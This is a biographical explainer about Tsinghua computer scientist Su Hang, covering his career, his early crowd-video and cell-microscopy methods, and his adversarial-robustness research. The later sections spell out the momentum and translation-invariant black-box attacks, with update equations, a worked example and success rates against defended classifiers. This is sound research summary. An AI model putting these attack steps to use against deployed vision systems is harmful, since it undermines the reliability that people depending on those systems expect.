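# Su Hang (苏航): education, research and career at Tsinghua University

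## Who is Su Hang, and what is his post at Tsinghua?

Su Hang (苏航), who publishes as Hang Su, is a computer scientist in the Department of Computer Science and Technology at Tsinghua University in Beijing. His field is machine learning, the part of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data. Most of his papers deal with computer vision, attacks that make AI models fail, the safety of large models, or robots. He works in TSAIL, a machine learning group directed by Tsinghua professors Bo Zhang and Jun Zhu.

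Much of his work concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets them wrong. Typically the input is a photograph and the change is noise too faint for a person to see, the case TSAIL describes on its project page, Tsinghua University's *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (for Deep Learning)* (2026). Given an image x with the correct label y, the attacker looks for a change δ, no larger than some limit ε, such that the model's answer on x + δ is no longer y. Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps giving correct outputs on such inputs. Researchers often report it as the percentage of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack, so a robustness figure means little without the attack and limit used to measure it.

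Trustworthiness is a looser term that covers properties such as safety, robustness, truthfulness, fairness and privacy. Each author chooses which properties to include, so two trustworthiness scores may not measure the same thing.

An agent is a model that plans and acts over several steps, using tools, memory or a body. Su, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents*, describe the cycle for agents that run on a language model. The agent passes a user's request to the model, the model picks an action such as querying a database or running code, and the result goes back to the model as input for the next round. Embodied AI perceives and acts through a robot or a simulated body. Hao, Tang and Zheng's *具身智能的关键挑战和技术* ("Key challenges and technologies of embodied AI") uses a stricter definition that requires a physical body with sensors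 and actuators, though it counts simulation among the field's core technologies.

### Other researchers called Hang Su

The name is common enough in computer science to cause confusion. dblp, a large bibliography of the field, lists eleven numbered researchers called *Hang Su*, and the one at Tsinghua is 0006. The other ten have affiliations that include the Politecnico di Milano, Vanderbilt University and Beihang University, which is also in Beijing. The numbered list leaves out at least one other Su Hang, a computer science lecturer at Beijing University of Technology whose papers include work on XQuery, a language for searching structured documents. dblp also has a long list of papers under the name Hang Su that nobody has yet matched to a particular person.

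Less careful indexes merge researchers who share the name. *Su, Hang*, an author page in the machine learning archive ML Anthology, lists 123 publications. Three of these, from 2023, 2024 and 2025, are by a different Su Hang and were co-written with Laurent Kneip. They are about working out motion from event cameras, which record changes in brightness at each pixel as they happen instead of taking whole frames, and similar sensors. In *About me*, this Su Hang introduces himself as a doctoral student of Kneip's at ShanghaiTech University and lists the three papers as his own. He finished his bachelor's degree in 2021, when the Tsinghua researcher had already been on the faculty for at least a year. The student writes his name 苏杭 and the Tsinghua researcher writes his 苏航, but both become Su Hang in Roman letters.

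Subject matter doesn't reliably distinguish them either. The ShanghaiTech student also co-wrote a 2022 paper on a defense against adversarial attacks, which could be mistaken for TSAIL work by its title alone. Co-authors are a better guide. A machine learning paper that Hang Su wrote with Jun Zhu is almost certainly by the Tsinghua researcher, while one written with Kneip is almost certainly by someone else.

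### From Shanghai to TSAIL

Su took all three of his degrees in electronic engineering, not computer science, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. He received his bachelor's in 2007, his master's in 2009 and his doctorate in 2014, according to his Tsinghua University department profile, *Hang Su*.

He then joined the Tsinghua SAIL (Statistical Artificial Intelligence & Learning) Group, which says it applies statistical inference and large-scale computing to text, images, video, networks and neuroscience. The projects listed on its page, where the latest news is from January 2016, range from probabilistic modeling and reinforcement learning (training a program by reward) to adversarial attacks and interpretable models. Zhang, the older of the group's two directors, was Zhu's thesis adviser. According to his *Short Biography*, Zhu received his doctorate from Tsinghua in 2009, spent two years as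 a postdoctoral researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and returned in September 2011.

The department employs Su, and he works in TSAIL, a research group that Zhang and Zhu direct. His profile lists him in the department, his papers list him alongside Zhu, and he does not have a director's title in the group. His colleague Xiaolin Hu has the same kind of position. Tsinghua University's *Xiaolin Hu* (2021) describes Hu as a faculty member of the department who works in the group.

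Su joined the TSAIL group as a postdoctoral researcher. An old TSAIL staff list from Tsinghua University includes him under "Postdocs", with social media and medical image analysis as his topics. The list is undated, but the students on it indicate when it was written. It includes Jiaming Song, Yang Song and Chengxu Zhuang as undergraduates, and all three graduated in 2016, according to Tsinghua University's *Alumni*, the group's list of former members. The seven people who graduated in 2015 are no longer listed as current students. The staff list therefore most likely dates from the 2015–16 academic year, when Su was a postdoc. His profile is consistent with this. It mentions a grant from the national postdoctoral science program, and the earliest paper on it with Zhu as a co-author came out in 2015.

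Su went from postdoc to faculty member some time between about 2016 and the start of 2020. Neither his profile nor his ITU biography (below) gives the year. *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a paper he wrote with Shixia Liu, Jing Wu and others, calls him an assistant professor in its author biography, so he was on the faculty by January 2020. The exact month he arrived at Tsinghua is also uncertain, but it cannot have been long after his doctorate.

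### Assistant or associate professor?

Tsinghua has published two profiles of Su Hang that give different titles. The profile with his degree dates lists him as an associate professor. Tsinghua's other *Hang Su* page has the same text, the same fifteen papers and the same email address, but lists him as "Assistant Professor". It was still online in 2026. Neither page has a date. The newest papers on both are from 2019, which shows only that someone last revised the shared text around then.

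The other evidence favors the higher rank. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technology, calls him an associate professor in a one-paragraph biography, *Hang Su*. The biography is also undated, but it mentions his part in a 2022 conference, so it is more recent than the January 2020 paper that lists him as an assistant professor. The simplest reading is that Tsinghua promoted him to associate professor after the paper went to press and that nobody took the old profile down.

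The corresponding Chinese title is less clear. Chinese universities have separate ranks for teaching and research posts, and their English websites often use the same titles for both. The middle teaching rank is 副教授, "associate professor", and its research counterpart is 副研究员, "associate research fellow". TSAIL's old English list gives both Xiaolin Hu and Jianmin Li as "Associate Professor". *Adversarial Attacks and Robustness Evaluation in Deep Learning* (Dong, 2021), Yinpeng Dong's doctoral thesis under Zhu, gives the examining committee's titles in Chinese. It lists Hu as 副教授 and Li, the committee's secretary, as 副研究员. The two documents are some five years apart, so Li could have moved from a teaching post to a research post in between, but a loose translation is more likely.

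Su could hold either title. The profile that lists him as an associate professor gives the rank in English, under the Chinese label for academic rank (职称). Neither version mentions tenure, whereas Hu's profile has "tenured" in brackets after his rank. The omission is weak evidence because the pages don't follow a common template, but the English evidence supports nothing more specific than "associate professor".

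Tsinghua now has a separate College of AI, but Su still appears to belong to the computer science department. The 2025 survey of agents, on which Su is first author, includes the college in its byline. However, the byline lists all seven authors under the same set of Tsinghua units (the department, the college, the Institute for AI, two research centers and a laboratory), so it doesn't show which of them Su belongs to. At least one of the seven is at the college. According to Tsinghua University's *Yinpeng DONG*, Dong left a postdoctoral post in the computer science department in February 2025 to become an assistant professor there. There is no such record for Su. His dblp bibliography page, *Hang Su 0006*, has entries up to February 2026 and still gives his affiliations as the computer science department and the joint machine learning center that Tsinghua runs with the German company Bosch.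 Bibliographies can be slow to record a change of job, so this is decent evidence but not proof that he has stayed.

### Academic service

Most of Su's service has been to large machine learning and computer vision conferences. His department profile lists him as a member or senior member of the program committees of IJCAI and AAAI, which are general AI conferences, and CVPR, the main computer vision conference. Committee members review submissions, and senior members oversee the reviewers. He has also reviewed for journals, including the *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence*. ITU also lists him as a workshop co-chair at AAAI 2022 and an area chair at NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference, where area chairs oversee a batch of submissions and recommend which to accept.

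Su has served on the China Computer Federation's technical committee on computer vision and the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence's technical committee on machine learning. He has led projects funded by the National Natural Science Foundation of China and was a core member of others, including one under the 973 program, a state scheme for basic research. He chairs the working group for IEEE P7018, a draft standard on the security and trustworthiness of generative AI models. Tsinghua and ITU both mention three awards for his papers, two from 2012 and one from 2018.

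### How many papers?

The published figures for his output, "around 60", "over 100" and 370 (the total in dblp), don't really conflict.

The lowest count of his papers is also the oldest, from a department profile whose text dates from about 2019. ITU's later figure of "over 100" refers to papers in "prestigious venues", so it may be meant to exclude some of his work. The ITU biography also lists more than 11,000 citations on Google Scholar.

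dblp tries to record everything. Its numbering for Su reaches 67 journal articles, 137 conference papers and 166 preprints, which are papers that authors post online before or instead of formal publication. Adding the three together counts a good deal of work twice. *Visual Generation Without Guidance*, for example, is there as a preprint from January 2025 and again as a paper at ICML, another of the main machine learning conferences, later that year. One cannot always catch such pairs by their titles: a benchmark for AI models that take in images as well as text went online in June 2024 as *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of Multimodal Large Language Models* and appeared at NeurIPS as *MultiTrust*. Without the preprints the total is 204, and that is the best single figure for his formally published work as of early 2026.

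It is still only approximate. The database lags a little: ML Anthology already has four papers from the 2026 ICLR conference that dblp lists only as preprints or not at all. Some of his work may also be among the papers that dblp has not assigned to anyone. Two of these, preprints from 2024, may well be his. They are about adversarial patches, printed patterns that fool a vision model, and one of their authors, Huanqian Yan, has written several journal articles with the Tsinghua Su.

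For 2025 alone, dblp lists 15 journal articles, 8 conference papers and 28 preprints under Su's name, with some papers counted twice. He is first author of only one, the survey of agents. On the rest he is a co-author, often listed near the end, where senior researchers in this field customarily appear.

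## What did he work on before adversarial robustness?

Seven of the fifteen papers on Su's Tsinghua University profile came out between 2012 and 2016, and he is the first author of all seven. Two are about crowds in surveillance video. The other five are about cells under a microscope or a way of learning from few labels that grew out of the cell work. One paper from each of these two groups won an award in 2012, two years before he finished his doctorate in Shanghai.

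### Crowds as fluids

Su wrote the two early crowd papers with Hua Yang, Shibao Zheng, Yawen Fan and Sha Wei, all from his department at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. They wanted a computer to recognize what a large crowd was doing. Tracking each person works badly in a dense crowd because people hide one another from the camera. An alternative is to treat the whole crowd as one moving substance. A closely related paper, *Crowd Event Perception Based on Spatiotemporal Weber Field* (Su, Wei and Wei, 2014), compares the footprints a crowd leaves in snow to the streamlines of a fluid. Its first author is Zhou Su, a different researcher, and Hang Su was its academic editor.

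*Crowd Event Perception Based on Spatio-temporal Viscous Fluid Field* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2012) turned the analogy into a recognition method. *The Large-Scale Crowd Behavior Perception Based on Spatio-Temporal Viscous Fluid Field* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2013) is a longer journal version. For each small patch of video, the method builds a matrix that records how much the brightness varies across the picture and from one frame to the next. It then picks out the strongest changes using eigenvalue analysis, a standard way to find the main directions of variation in a matrix. Together these changes make up an abstract "fluid field".

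Zhou Su and colleagues give an example of this kind of signal, from a line of pixels across a paved path. While people are crossing the line, between about the 30th and 80th frames, the brightness changes both along the line and over time. After they leave, almost all the remaining variation is along the line and comes from fixed features such as strong edges, so variation over time distinguishes the moving crowd from them.

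"Viscous" in the name refers to the effect people have on one another. In a viscous fluid, neighboring layers moving at different speeds drag on each other, an effect called shear. Su and colleagues calculate a similar force within the crowd. Roughly speaking, this force is small where everyone moves together and large where movements conflict, such as where someone walks against the flow.

In the last step, the method groups neighboring pixels with similar features and assigns each group a motion type from a fixed vocabulary, so that the video becomes a collection of "words". Latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical model best known for finding topics in documents, then groups words that tend to occur together into topics, which the method uses to recognize the event.

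In tests on two public video datasets, PETS2009 and UMN, Su and colleagues found the method more robust and effective than conventional ones. The 2012 paper won the Best Paper Award at AVSS, a video surveillance conference held in Beijing that year. Su's team had designed the features by hand. Deep learning, in which a neural network learns its own features from data, has since become common in crowd analysis. One drawback, as Zhou, Liu and colleagues point out in *Crowd Descriptors and Interpretable Gathering Understanding*, is that users may reject a model they can't interpret.

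At Tsinghua, Su moved from recognizing crowd behavior to predicting where people will go. *Forecast the Plausible Paths in Crowd Scenes*, which he wrote with Jun Zhu, Yinpeng Dong and Bo Zhang, appeared at IJCAI in 2017. A year later he was second author, after Haosheng Zou, of an AAAI paper on imitating how pedestrians make decisions. None of his Shanghai co-authors worked on these two papers, but dblp lists papers he wrote with one of them, Zheng, in 2024 and 2025.

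### Why cells are hard to see

Su did the cell work with people from the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. Takeo Kanade's *Tracking a Large Number of Migrating and Proliferating Cells* describes the larger project there, a system that follows every living cell in a microscope video as it moves, divides or dies, and produces a family tree of the whole population. Seungil Huh's 2013 doctoral thesis, *Toward an Automated System for the Analysis of Cell Behavior*, was on the same problem, and Kanade co-chaired its committee. The fourth member of the team, Zhaozheng Yin, was at Missouri University of Science and Technology by 2012.

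Before a program can track cells, it has to work out which pixels belong to them, a task called segmentation. Living cells are nearly transparent, so an ordinary microscope shows little. A phase-contrast microscope converts the slight delay in light passing through a cell into differences in brightness. This lets biologists watch cells for days without staining them, but it also puts bright halos around the cells, and their contrast with the background is often low. *Segmentation of phase contrast microscopy images* (Jaccard, Szita and Griffin, 2017) gives low contrast and artifacts as the two reasons these images remain hard to process automatically.

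Cells don't all look alike either. Most appear dark, but a cell that is dividing or dying becomes thicker and appears bright. The delay grows with thickness:

θ = (2π/λ)(n₁ − n₂)t

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, t is the thickness of the cell, and n₁ and n₂ are the refractive indices of the cell and the liquid around it. In 2010 Yin, Kanade and two others had published a method for recovering this delay from the image. To simplify the mathematics, they replaced the term e^(iθ) with 1 + iθ, which is accurate only when θ is close to zero. The error is about 0.005 at θ = 0.1, but about 1.15 at θ = π/2 (a delay of a quarter of a wavelength), which is larger than the term's magnitude of 1. The method therefore missed many of the bright cells.

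### A dictionary of diffraction patterns

Su, Yin and colleagues, in *Phase Contrast Image Restoration via Dictionary Representation of Diffraction Patterns*, dropped that approximation in 2012. They used a dictionary of 15 patterns instead. Each is the pattern of spot and rings that a single point would produce if it delayed light by a certain amount, and the 15 delays are evenly spaced around a full cycle. The method then looks for the mixture of patterns at each pixel that best explains the picture. In symbols,

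g ≈ Σ HₘΨₘ

where g is the image, Hₘ holds the pattern for the m-th delay, and Ψₘ gives the amount of that pattern at each pixel. No amount can be negative.

Many mixtures would fit the image about equally well. The method favors mixtures whose amounts have a small total, which tends to leave most amounts at zero, and change smoothly from one pixel to the next. In each round, it picks the pattern that best matches the image, works out how much of it each pixel contains, and subtracts the result. The next round uses what is left. Su and colleagues used three rounds because they reasoned that an image contains dark cells, bright cells and background. A clustering algorithm then sorts the pixels into five classes: these three and the edges of each kind of cell.

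They tested the method on three videos totaling 1,600 frames and checked the results against 9,499 cells they had marked by hand in a sample of frames. The F-score in the table combines precision (the share of what the program marked that was correct) with recall (the share of what it should have marked that it found), and a perfect score is 1. The last two columns are for a second task, telling dividing or dying cells from the rest.

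| Cells in the video | F-score, dictionary | F-score, 2010 method | Precision, dividing or dying | Recall, dividing or dying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow artery lining | 0.915 | 0.868 | 71.3% | 98.6% |
| Mouse muscle stem cells | 0.941 | 0.175 | 78.3% | 97.9% |
| C2C12 muscle precursor cells | 0.930 | 0.321 | 67.8% | 98.3% |

The improvement on the first video is modest. The improvements on the other two are very large, partly because the older method handled bright cells poorly. The test compared the dictionary only with that method, which came from the same circle of researchers, so the table is better evidence that the dictionary fixed a known fault than that it outperformed everything else available in 2012.

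On the second task, the program found nearly all the dividing or dying cells, but between a fifth and a third of the cells it flagged were doing neither, often because it mistook a halo for a bright cell. It also analyzed one frame at a time, although division and death take several. Su and colleagues suggested using it to list candidates that other methods could then check across frames. The paper won the Young Investigator Award at MICCAI, a leading conference on medical image computing.

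### Did he visit Carnegie Mellon?

Su was affiliated with Carnegie Mellon and probably spent time there, but the dates of any visit are unknown. The 2012 paper lists him under both Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute. This is stronger evidence than co-authorship alone, because the paper gives each author's affiliations separately and lists Yin, for instance, only under Missouri.

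Two papers from 2015 again list Su under the Robotics Institute, this time alongside Tsinghua. He was working in Beijing by then, so he didn't have to be in Pittsburgh to have the affiliation. A stay there during his doctorate would explain it best, but neither the papers nor his Tsinghua profile mentions one.

### Spreading a few labels

The dictionary method ran without human help once its settings were fixed. In *Cell Segmentation in Phase Contrast Microscopy Images via Semi-Supervised Classification*, Su, Yin and colleagues (2013) had a person label a few examples. Their program used semi-supervised learning, which means it learned from these examples and a large number of unlabeled ones. The program first groups neighboring pixels with similar delays, which reduces an image of about 1.4 million pixels to a few thousand small regions. It then links similar regions, giving more similar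 pairs a higher weight, and spreads the labels along the links.

Suppose there are five regions, A to E, in a chain. C and D look very similar, so the link between them has a weight of 3, and the other links have a weight of 1. A person labels A as a cell, which gives it a score of 1, and E as background, which gives it 0. Every other region's score must be the weighted average of its neighbors' scores. The only scores that satisfy this are 0.7 for B, 0.4 for C and 0.3 for D. If anything above 0.5 counts as a cell, B is a cell and C and D are background.

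Suppose also that this is wrong, and C and D are really cells of a kind the person hadn't labeled. In active learning, the program chooses which examples a person labels. A simple rule is to choose the least certain one, here C, because its score is closest to 0.5. When the person corrects C to 1, D's score rises from 0.3 to 0.75, so D now counts as a cell too, although nobody has looked at it.

Su, Yin and colleagues (2015), in *Active Sample Selection and Correction Propagation on a Gradually-Augmented Graph*, worked out how to do this quickly for thousands of regions. The first round of scores comes from

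Yᵤ = Lᵤᵤ⁻¹ Wᵤₗ Yₗ

where Yₗ holds the human labels, Wᵤₗ the weights between unlabeled and labeled regions, and Lᵤᵤ the links that involve the unlabeled ones. Inverting Lᵤᵤ is slow because it has a row for every unlabeled region. After a correction, their method reuses the inverse that it already has, which they call Γ:

new Yᵤ = Yᵤ + Γᵤₖ Γₖₖ⁻¹ (Yₛ − Yₖ)

The term in brackets is the size of the correction, which is the person's label minus the old score. For region C it is 0.6. The factor in front of it depends on how closely a region is tied to the corrected one. For D the factor is 0.75, so D's score goes up by 0.45. The only new matrix to invert, Γₖₖ, has one row per corrected region. In the cell experiments that meant about ten rows instead of 1,000 to 10,000, so a person could click on mistakes and see the effect without a long wait.

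In *Interactive Cell Segmentation Based on Active and Semi-Supervised Learning* (2015), Su, Yin and colleagues also had the program choose the first regions to label, before there were any scores for measuring uncertainty. The program looks for the set of regions that minimizes an upper limit on the expected error. It can calculate this limit before anyone has labeled anything, because the limit depends on the links and on which regions get labels, but not on what the labels are. Trying every possible set would take far too long, so the program adds one region at a time, which may miss the best set.

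In both 2015 papers, a small amount of checking greatly improved the results. In the cell study, a person labeled regions in the first frame of a video, and the program reused those labels on later frames, but it made more mistakes as the cells changed. Checking the first 2% of regions raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points, and with enough checking the program found over 98% of the cells. Labeling each frame from scratch eventually worked about as well but took more labels.

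The other paper tested the method on handwritten digits and spoken letters, using noisy training data with 5% of the labels deliberately wrong. Checking the first 3% of examples improved accuracy by about 10%, so the approach isn't specific to microscopy. Both papers measure human effort in labels and don't report how long the work took. Time may matter more to a biologist, because a program that selects doubtful regions will tend to pick the ones that are hardest to judge.

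The interactive cell study connects this work to Su's later career, because its co-authors include Jun Zhu, the co-director of TSAIL, as well as Kanade, Yin and Huh. Su's next paper on learning from graphs, *Efficient and Robust Semi-supervised Learning over a Sparse-Regularized Graph*, appeared in 2016 at ECCV, a large computer vision conference. Yin was again a co-author, and the others, Zhu, Bo Zhang and Yinpeng Dong, were all from Tsinghua. Dong also worked on the path forecasting paper the following year.

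## What has he done in Jun Zhu's group, and with whom?

In Jun Zhu's group, Su first worked on making neural networks easier to understand, then on ways to fool them, and later on measuring how well they resist being fooled.

### Neurons with a meaning

Most artificial neurons in a neural network, units that each output one number, don't correspond to anything a person could name. In *Improving Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Semantic Information* (2017), Yinpeng Dong, Su, Zhu and Bo Zhang tried to train a network whose neurons did. Dong, the first author, was still an undergraduate.

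The network wrote one-sentence descriptions of short YouTube clips. It learned from 1,200 clips, each with about 40 descriptions by people. The team ran latent Dirichlet allocation, the topic model Su had used for crowds, on these descriptions and got 100 topics. One had "dog", "tail" and "barking" among its top words, and another had "dancing" and "stage". Training then minimized

L = −log p(y|x) + λ‖f(v) − s‖²

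The first term is small when the network gives a high probability to y, a human description of clip x. In the second term, v is the average output of the neurons over the clip, f is a small network that predicts topics from v, and s is a list of ones and zeros marking which topics occur. The weight λ sets how much the topics count.

After training, the team switched off one neuron at a time and assigned each topic to the neuron whose absence most worsened the prediction of that topic. People could then correct the network by supplying a topic that a description had missed, such as a polar bear. The program raised the output of the matching neurons and adjusted the network to fit. The team called this adjustment "correction propagation", the name Su had used for spreading corrected cell labels.

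The team corrected the first halves of 20 badly described clips, and the descriptions of 17 of the second halves improved. The test was fairly easy because the two halves of a clip tend to look alike. The topics didn't make the descriptions worse overall. One score for similarity to human descriptions rose from 0.416 to 0.446, and another hardly changed.

The group began working on adversarial examples at about the same time. In a 2026 interview with the technology outlet DeepTech, *对话清华董胤蓬* ("A conversation with Tsinghua's Dong Yinpeng"), Dong dates the start of this work to late 2016 or early 2017. He had heard about adversarial examples at a group meeting, and they suggested that networks and people recognize things in different ways. He says the group was curious about how networks work and didn't think of adversarial examples as a security problem. In August 2017 Dong, Su, Zhu and Fan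 Bao combined interpretability and adversarial examples in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*.

### Fooling a model from the outside

Two months later, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) introduced the group's best-known attack in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, which appeared at CVPR in 2018. Su is the fourth of seven authors.

The attacker in this paper wants an image classifier to give a wrong answer but doesn't know how the classifier works inside and can't test images on it. This is called a black-box attack, while in a white-box attack the attacker has full access to the model. The black-box attacker alters an image to fool a different model, called a surrogate, and relies on the altered image to fool the target too. In the main experiments, the limit ε on the change to each pixel was 16 on a scale from 0 to 255.

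This often works, a property called transferability. Dong and colleagues say this is because models trained for the same task have similar boundaries between categories around any given image. But each model also has unusual regions where it makes mistakes that others don't, and an attack that ends up in one of the surrogate's regions fools only the surrogate.

Attacks of this kind use the gradient, which gives, for each pixel, how quickly the model's error grows as that pixel gets brighter. The simplest attack takes one big step in that direction. It transfers fairly well but often fails even on the surrogate. An iterative attack takes many small steps and almost always fools the surrogate, but it tends to end up in a pocket. The momentum method also takes small steps, but it keeps a running total of past gradients:

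gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇J(xₜ, y) / ‖∇J(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, y is its correct label, J is the model's error and ∇J is the gradient. The bars with a small 1 stand for the sum of the gradient's absolute values, and dividing by it puts every gradient on the same scale. g is the running total, which starts at zero, and μ sets how much of the old total to keep. Setting μ to 0 gives the plain iterative attack, and setting it to 1, which worked best, keeps all of the old total. "Sign" turns each positive number into +1 and each negative one into −1. The step size α is ε divided by the number of steps, so no pixel can change by more than ε.

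Suppose an image has two pixels, both with a value of 100, and ε = 4 and μ = 1. With two steps, each step changes a pixel by 2. If the first gradient is (0.6, 0.2), its absolute values add up to 0.8, and dividing by that sum gives (0.75, 0.25), which is also the running total. Both numbers are positive, so both pixels go up to 102. If the next gradient is (9, −1), dividing by 10 gives (0.9, −0.1), and the running total becomes (1.65, 0.15). Both numbers are still positive, so both pixels go up to 104.

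The plain iterative attack would have followed the −1 and moved the second pixel back to 100. If the −1 reflects a quirk of the surrogate, that step leads toward a pocket. Without the division, the gradients would have added up to (9.6, −0.8), and the large second gradient would have outweighed the first.

The table gives the share of 1,000 images that fooled each model when the attacker used a network called Inception v3 as the surrogate. The defended models had trained on adversarial examples, including some made with other models.

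| Attack | Inception v3 (surrogate) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 | Three defended models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% | 4.8–11.3% |
| Iterative | 100% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% | 4.1–7.5% |
| Momentum | 100% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% | 7.8–15.2% |

Momentum roughly doubled the iterative attack's success on models the attacker hadn't seen. Avoiding pockets may be only part of the reason, since Dong and colleagues point out that steadier steps also increase the total change to the image, which could help by itself. In the two-pixel example, momentum changes both pixels by the full 4, while the plain attack changes only one.

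Attacking several surrogate models at once helped even more. Images made against three ordinary models fooled a fourth 70% to 88% of the time. Images made against six models fooled a defended model outside that set 23% to 40% of the time, but two of the six were themselves defended, so the images had already been tuned against similar defenses.

A competition at the 2017 NIPS conference (now NeurIPS) tested the method more independently, because the organizers ran each attack against other teams' defenses. The method won both attack contests, one for causing any wrong answer and one for causing a specific wrong answer.

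The method has since become a standard point of comparison. According to Tsinghua University's profile of Dong, the paper has over 3,600 citations, and Google, OpenAI and IBM include the method in their testing software. Later researchers substituted other forms of momentum, and *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) still presents the original as a typical attack of its kind.

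It was less effective against defended models. In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019), Dong, Pang and colleagues, again including Su and Zhu, found that these models rely on different parts of an image than ordinary ones do. The team therefore looked for changes that still fool the surrogate when the image shifts by a few pixels. Checking every shift of up to 10 pixels would take 441 gradients per step. Because small shifts barely affect this kind of network, the team could calculate one gradient and blur it instead, with nearly the same result. The best version fooled eight defenses 82% of the time on average.

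### Which models hold up?

With so many attacks and defenses in use, published results began to conflict. One study found transformers, which relate patches of an image to one another, more robust than convolutional networks, which slide small filters across it, while another found no difference. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023; published in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* in 2025) attributes the conflict to the studies' different limits on how much an image could be changed. It uses robustness curves, an idea from a 2020 paper by Dong, Su, Zhu and others. A program searches for the smallest change to each image that makes the model fail, and the curve shows the model's accuracy at every limit.

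Comparing models at a single limit on the size of changes can mislead. At a limit of 4 (on the 0 to 255 scale), one version of ResNet-152 got 46.7% of images right and another, which had trained against changes of up to 16, got 41.0%. At a limit of 8, the second version did better.

Liu and colleagues studied 55 models that sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection. They used eight attacks. Three gave the attacker full access to the model, and the other five, including the momentum method, relied on transfer. They also used ten sets of images to test natural robustness, which is accuracy on images that nobody has tampered with but that may differ from the training data. Three sets were ordinary photographs, and the others included sketches, unusual viewpoints and pictures with blur or bad weather.

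Adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples, improved robustness under attack the most. The table lists some models trained this way. AutoAttack is a strong white-box attack, and the limit is 4.

| Model | Type | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 24 | 67.0% | 34.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Convolutional | 84 | 77.2% | 56.8% |
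| ConvNeXt-L | Convolutional | 189 | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| ViT-B | Transformer | 83 | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| Swin-B | Transformer | 84 | 76.6% | 57.3% |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 187 | 79.7% | 62.3% |

The results support a narrower claim than Liu and colleagues' conclusion that adversarial training works especially well on transformers. Swin, a transformer that works at several scales, scored highest, but ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, was within about two points of it at the same size. ViT-B, a plainer transformer, was seven points behind ConvNeXt-B. They attribute the robustness of the newer networks to design features such as larger filters, but they didn't test those features one by one. Even Swin-L got more than a third of the images wrong, although the images could be altered only a quarter as much as in the momentum paper.

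Adversarial training usually lowered performance on natural images. ConvNeXt-L's average over the ten natural test sets fell from 51.0% to 44.4%. The study calls this trade-off inherent, which is too strong, because ViT-B's average rose from 35.8% to 39.1%. Training first on a larger collection of 14 million pictures did help on natural images, raising the average for ViT-L, a bigger version of ViT-B, from 35.4% to 57.4%.

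### The people he worked with

Dong co-authored most of this work. He began his doctorate under Zhu in 2017, and the first two research chapters of his thesis cover the momentum and translation-invariant methods. He is now at the College of AI and still publishes with Su.

Tianyu Pang worked on both attack papers, but his main subject was defense. His slides, *Adversarially Robust Machine Learning*, present a paper with Su, Dong, Zhu and Xiao Yang on why studies of adversarial training reached different conclusions about which method was best. Much of the disagreement came from weight decay, a setting that keeps a network's internal numbers small. Slightly different values could reverse the ranking of methods. In the 2023 study, Liu and colleagues also tested weight decay on a Swin network and found that increasing it made robustness slightly worse. They suggest that newer network designs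 and more varied training images already serve the same purpose.

Xiao Yang's papers with Su are often about face recognition. In one, they use adversarial changes to hide a person's identity from recognition systems, and in another they use printed 3D patches to fool them. Xingxing Wei was a postdoctoral researcher with Zhu from 2017 to 2019 and worked with Su on adversarial changes to video. He then moved to Beihang University, where he became a full professor in 2024, and he and Su have since published defenses against adversarial patches.

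Su continued the interpretability work with Xiaolin Hu. In 2018, they published a CVPR paper with Zhang and Yulong Wang on finding the paths through a network that matter most for a decision. Hu also co-wrote the momentum paper.

Su's work with Alibaba includes a paper on attacking image search and reports on two attack competitions in 2021. Alibaba researchers Yuefeng Chen, Yuan He and Hui Xue co-wrote all three papers and the 2023 robustness study.

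Su also kept working with Shibao Zheng, his old co-author in Shanghai. dblp lists joint papers from most years since Su moved to Beijing. They were at first mainly about crowds and recognizing the same person in different cameras, and later about adversarial attacks. Chang Liu, who shares first authorship of the 2023 study with Dong, comes from Zheng's institute at Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

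### Which paper won the 2018 award?

Tsinghua University's profile of Su lists a Platinum Best Paper Award from ICME 2018, a multimedia conference, but doesn't name the paper. It is almost certainly "Essay-Anchor Attentive Multi-Modal Bilinear Pooling for Textbook Question Answering", by Juzheng Li, Su, Zhu and Zhang, because the dblp bibliography lists no other paper by Su at ICME 2018. The paper isn't among the fifteen on his profile.

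In *Textbook Question Answering Under Instructor Guidance With Memory Networks*, Li, Su and colleagues (2018) worked on textbook question answering, in which a program reads long passages and pictures and picks the best answer to a question. Their method looks for contradictions between each possible answer and the textbook. The paper does not involve adversarial examples.

### How much of the work was his?

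Su is rarely the first author of these papers. He was first author of the 2017 paper on forecasting paths through crowds, but dblp lists none with his name first from 2018 to 2020. His name usually comes between a student's and Zhu's, which suggests that he helped supervise the work but is weak evidence of who had the ideas.

The order of his and Zhu's names is even less informative. Su is listed last, just after Zhu, on two NeurIPS 2020 papers, but their preprints reverse the two names. The order changed the other way on a paper about hiding faces from recognition systems, where Su was last on the 2020 preprint but Zhu came after him in the 2021 conference version.

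A better clue is the corresponding author, who answers questions about a paper and is often the senior person responsible for it. Zhu is the corresponding author of the momentum and translation-invariant papers, and Su is the corresponding author of the 2023 robustness study, so it is safer to credit Su with a leading part in that study than in the attacks described in the other two papers. The momentum paper doesn't list who did what, and its acknowledgments mention only funding.

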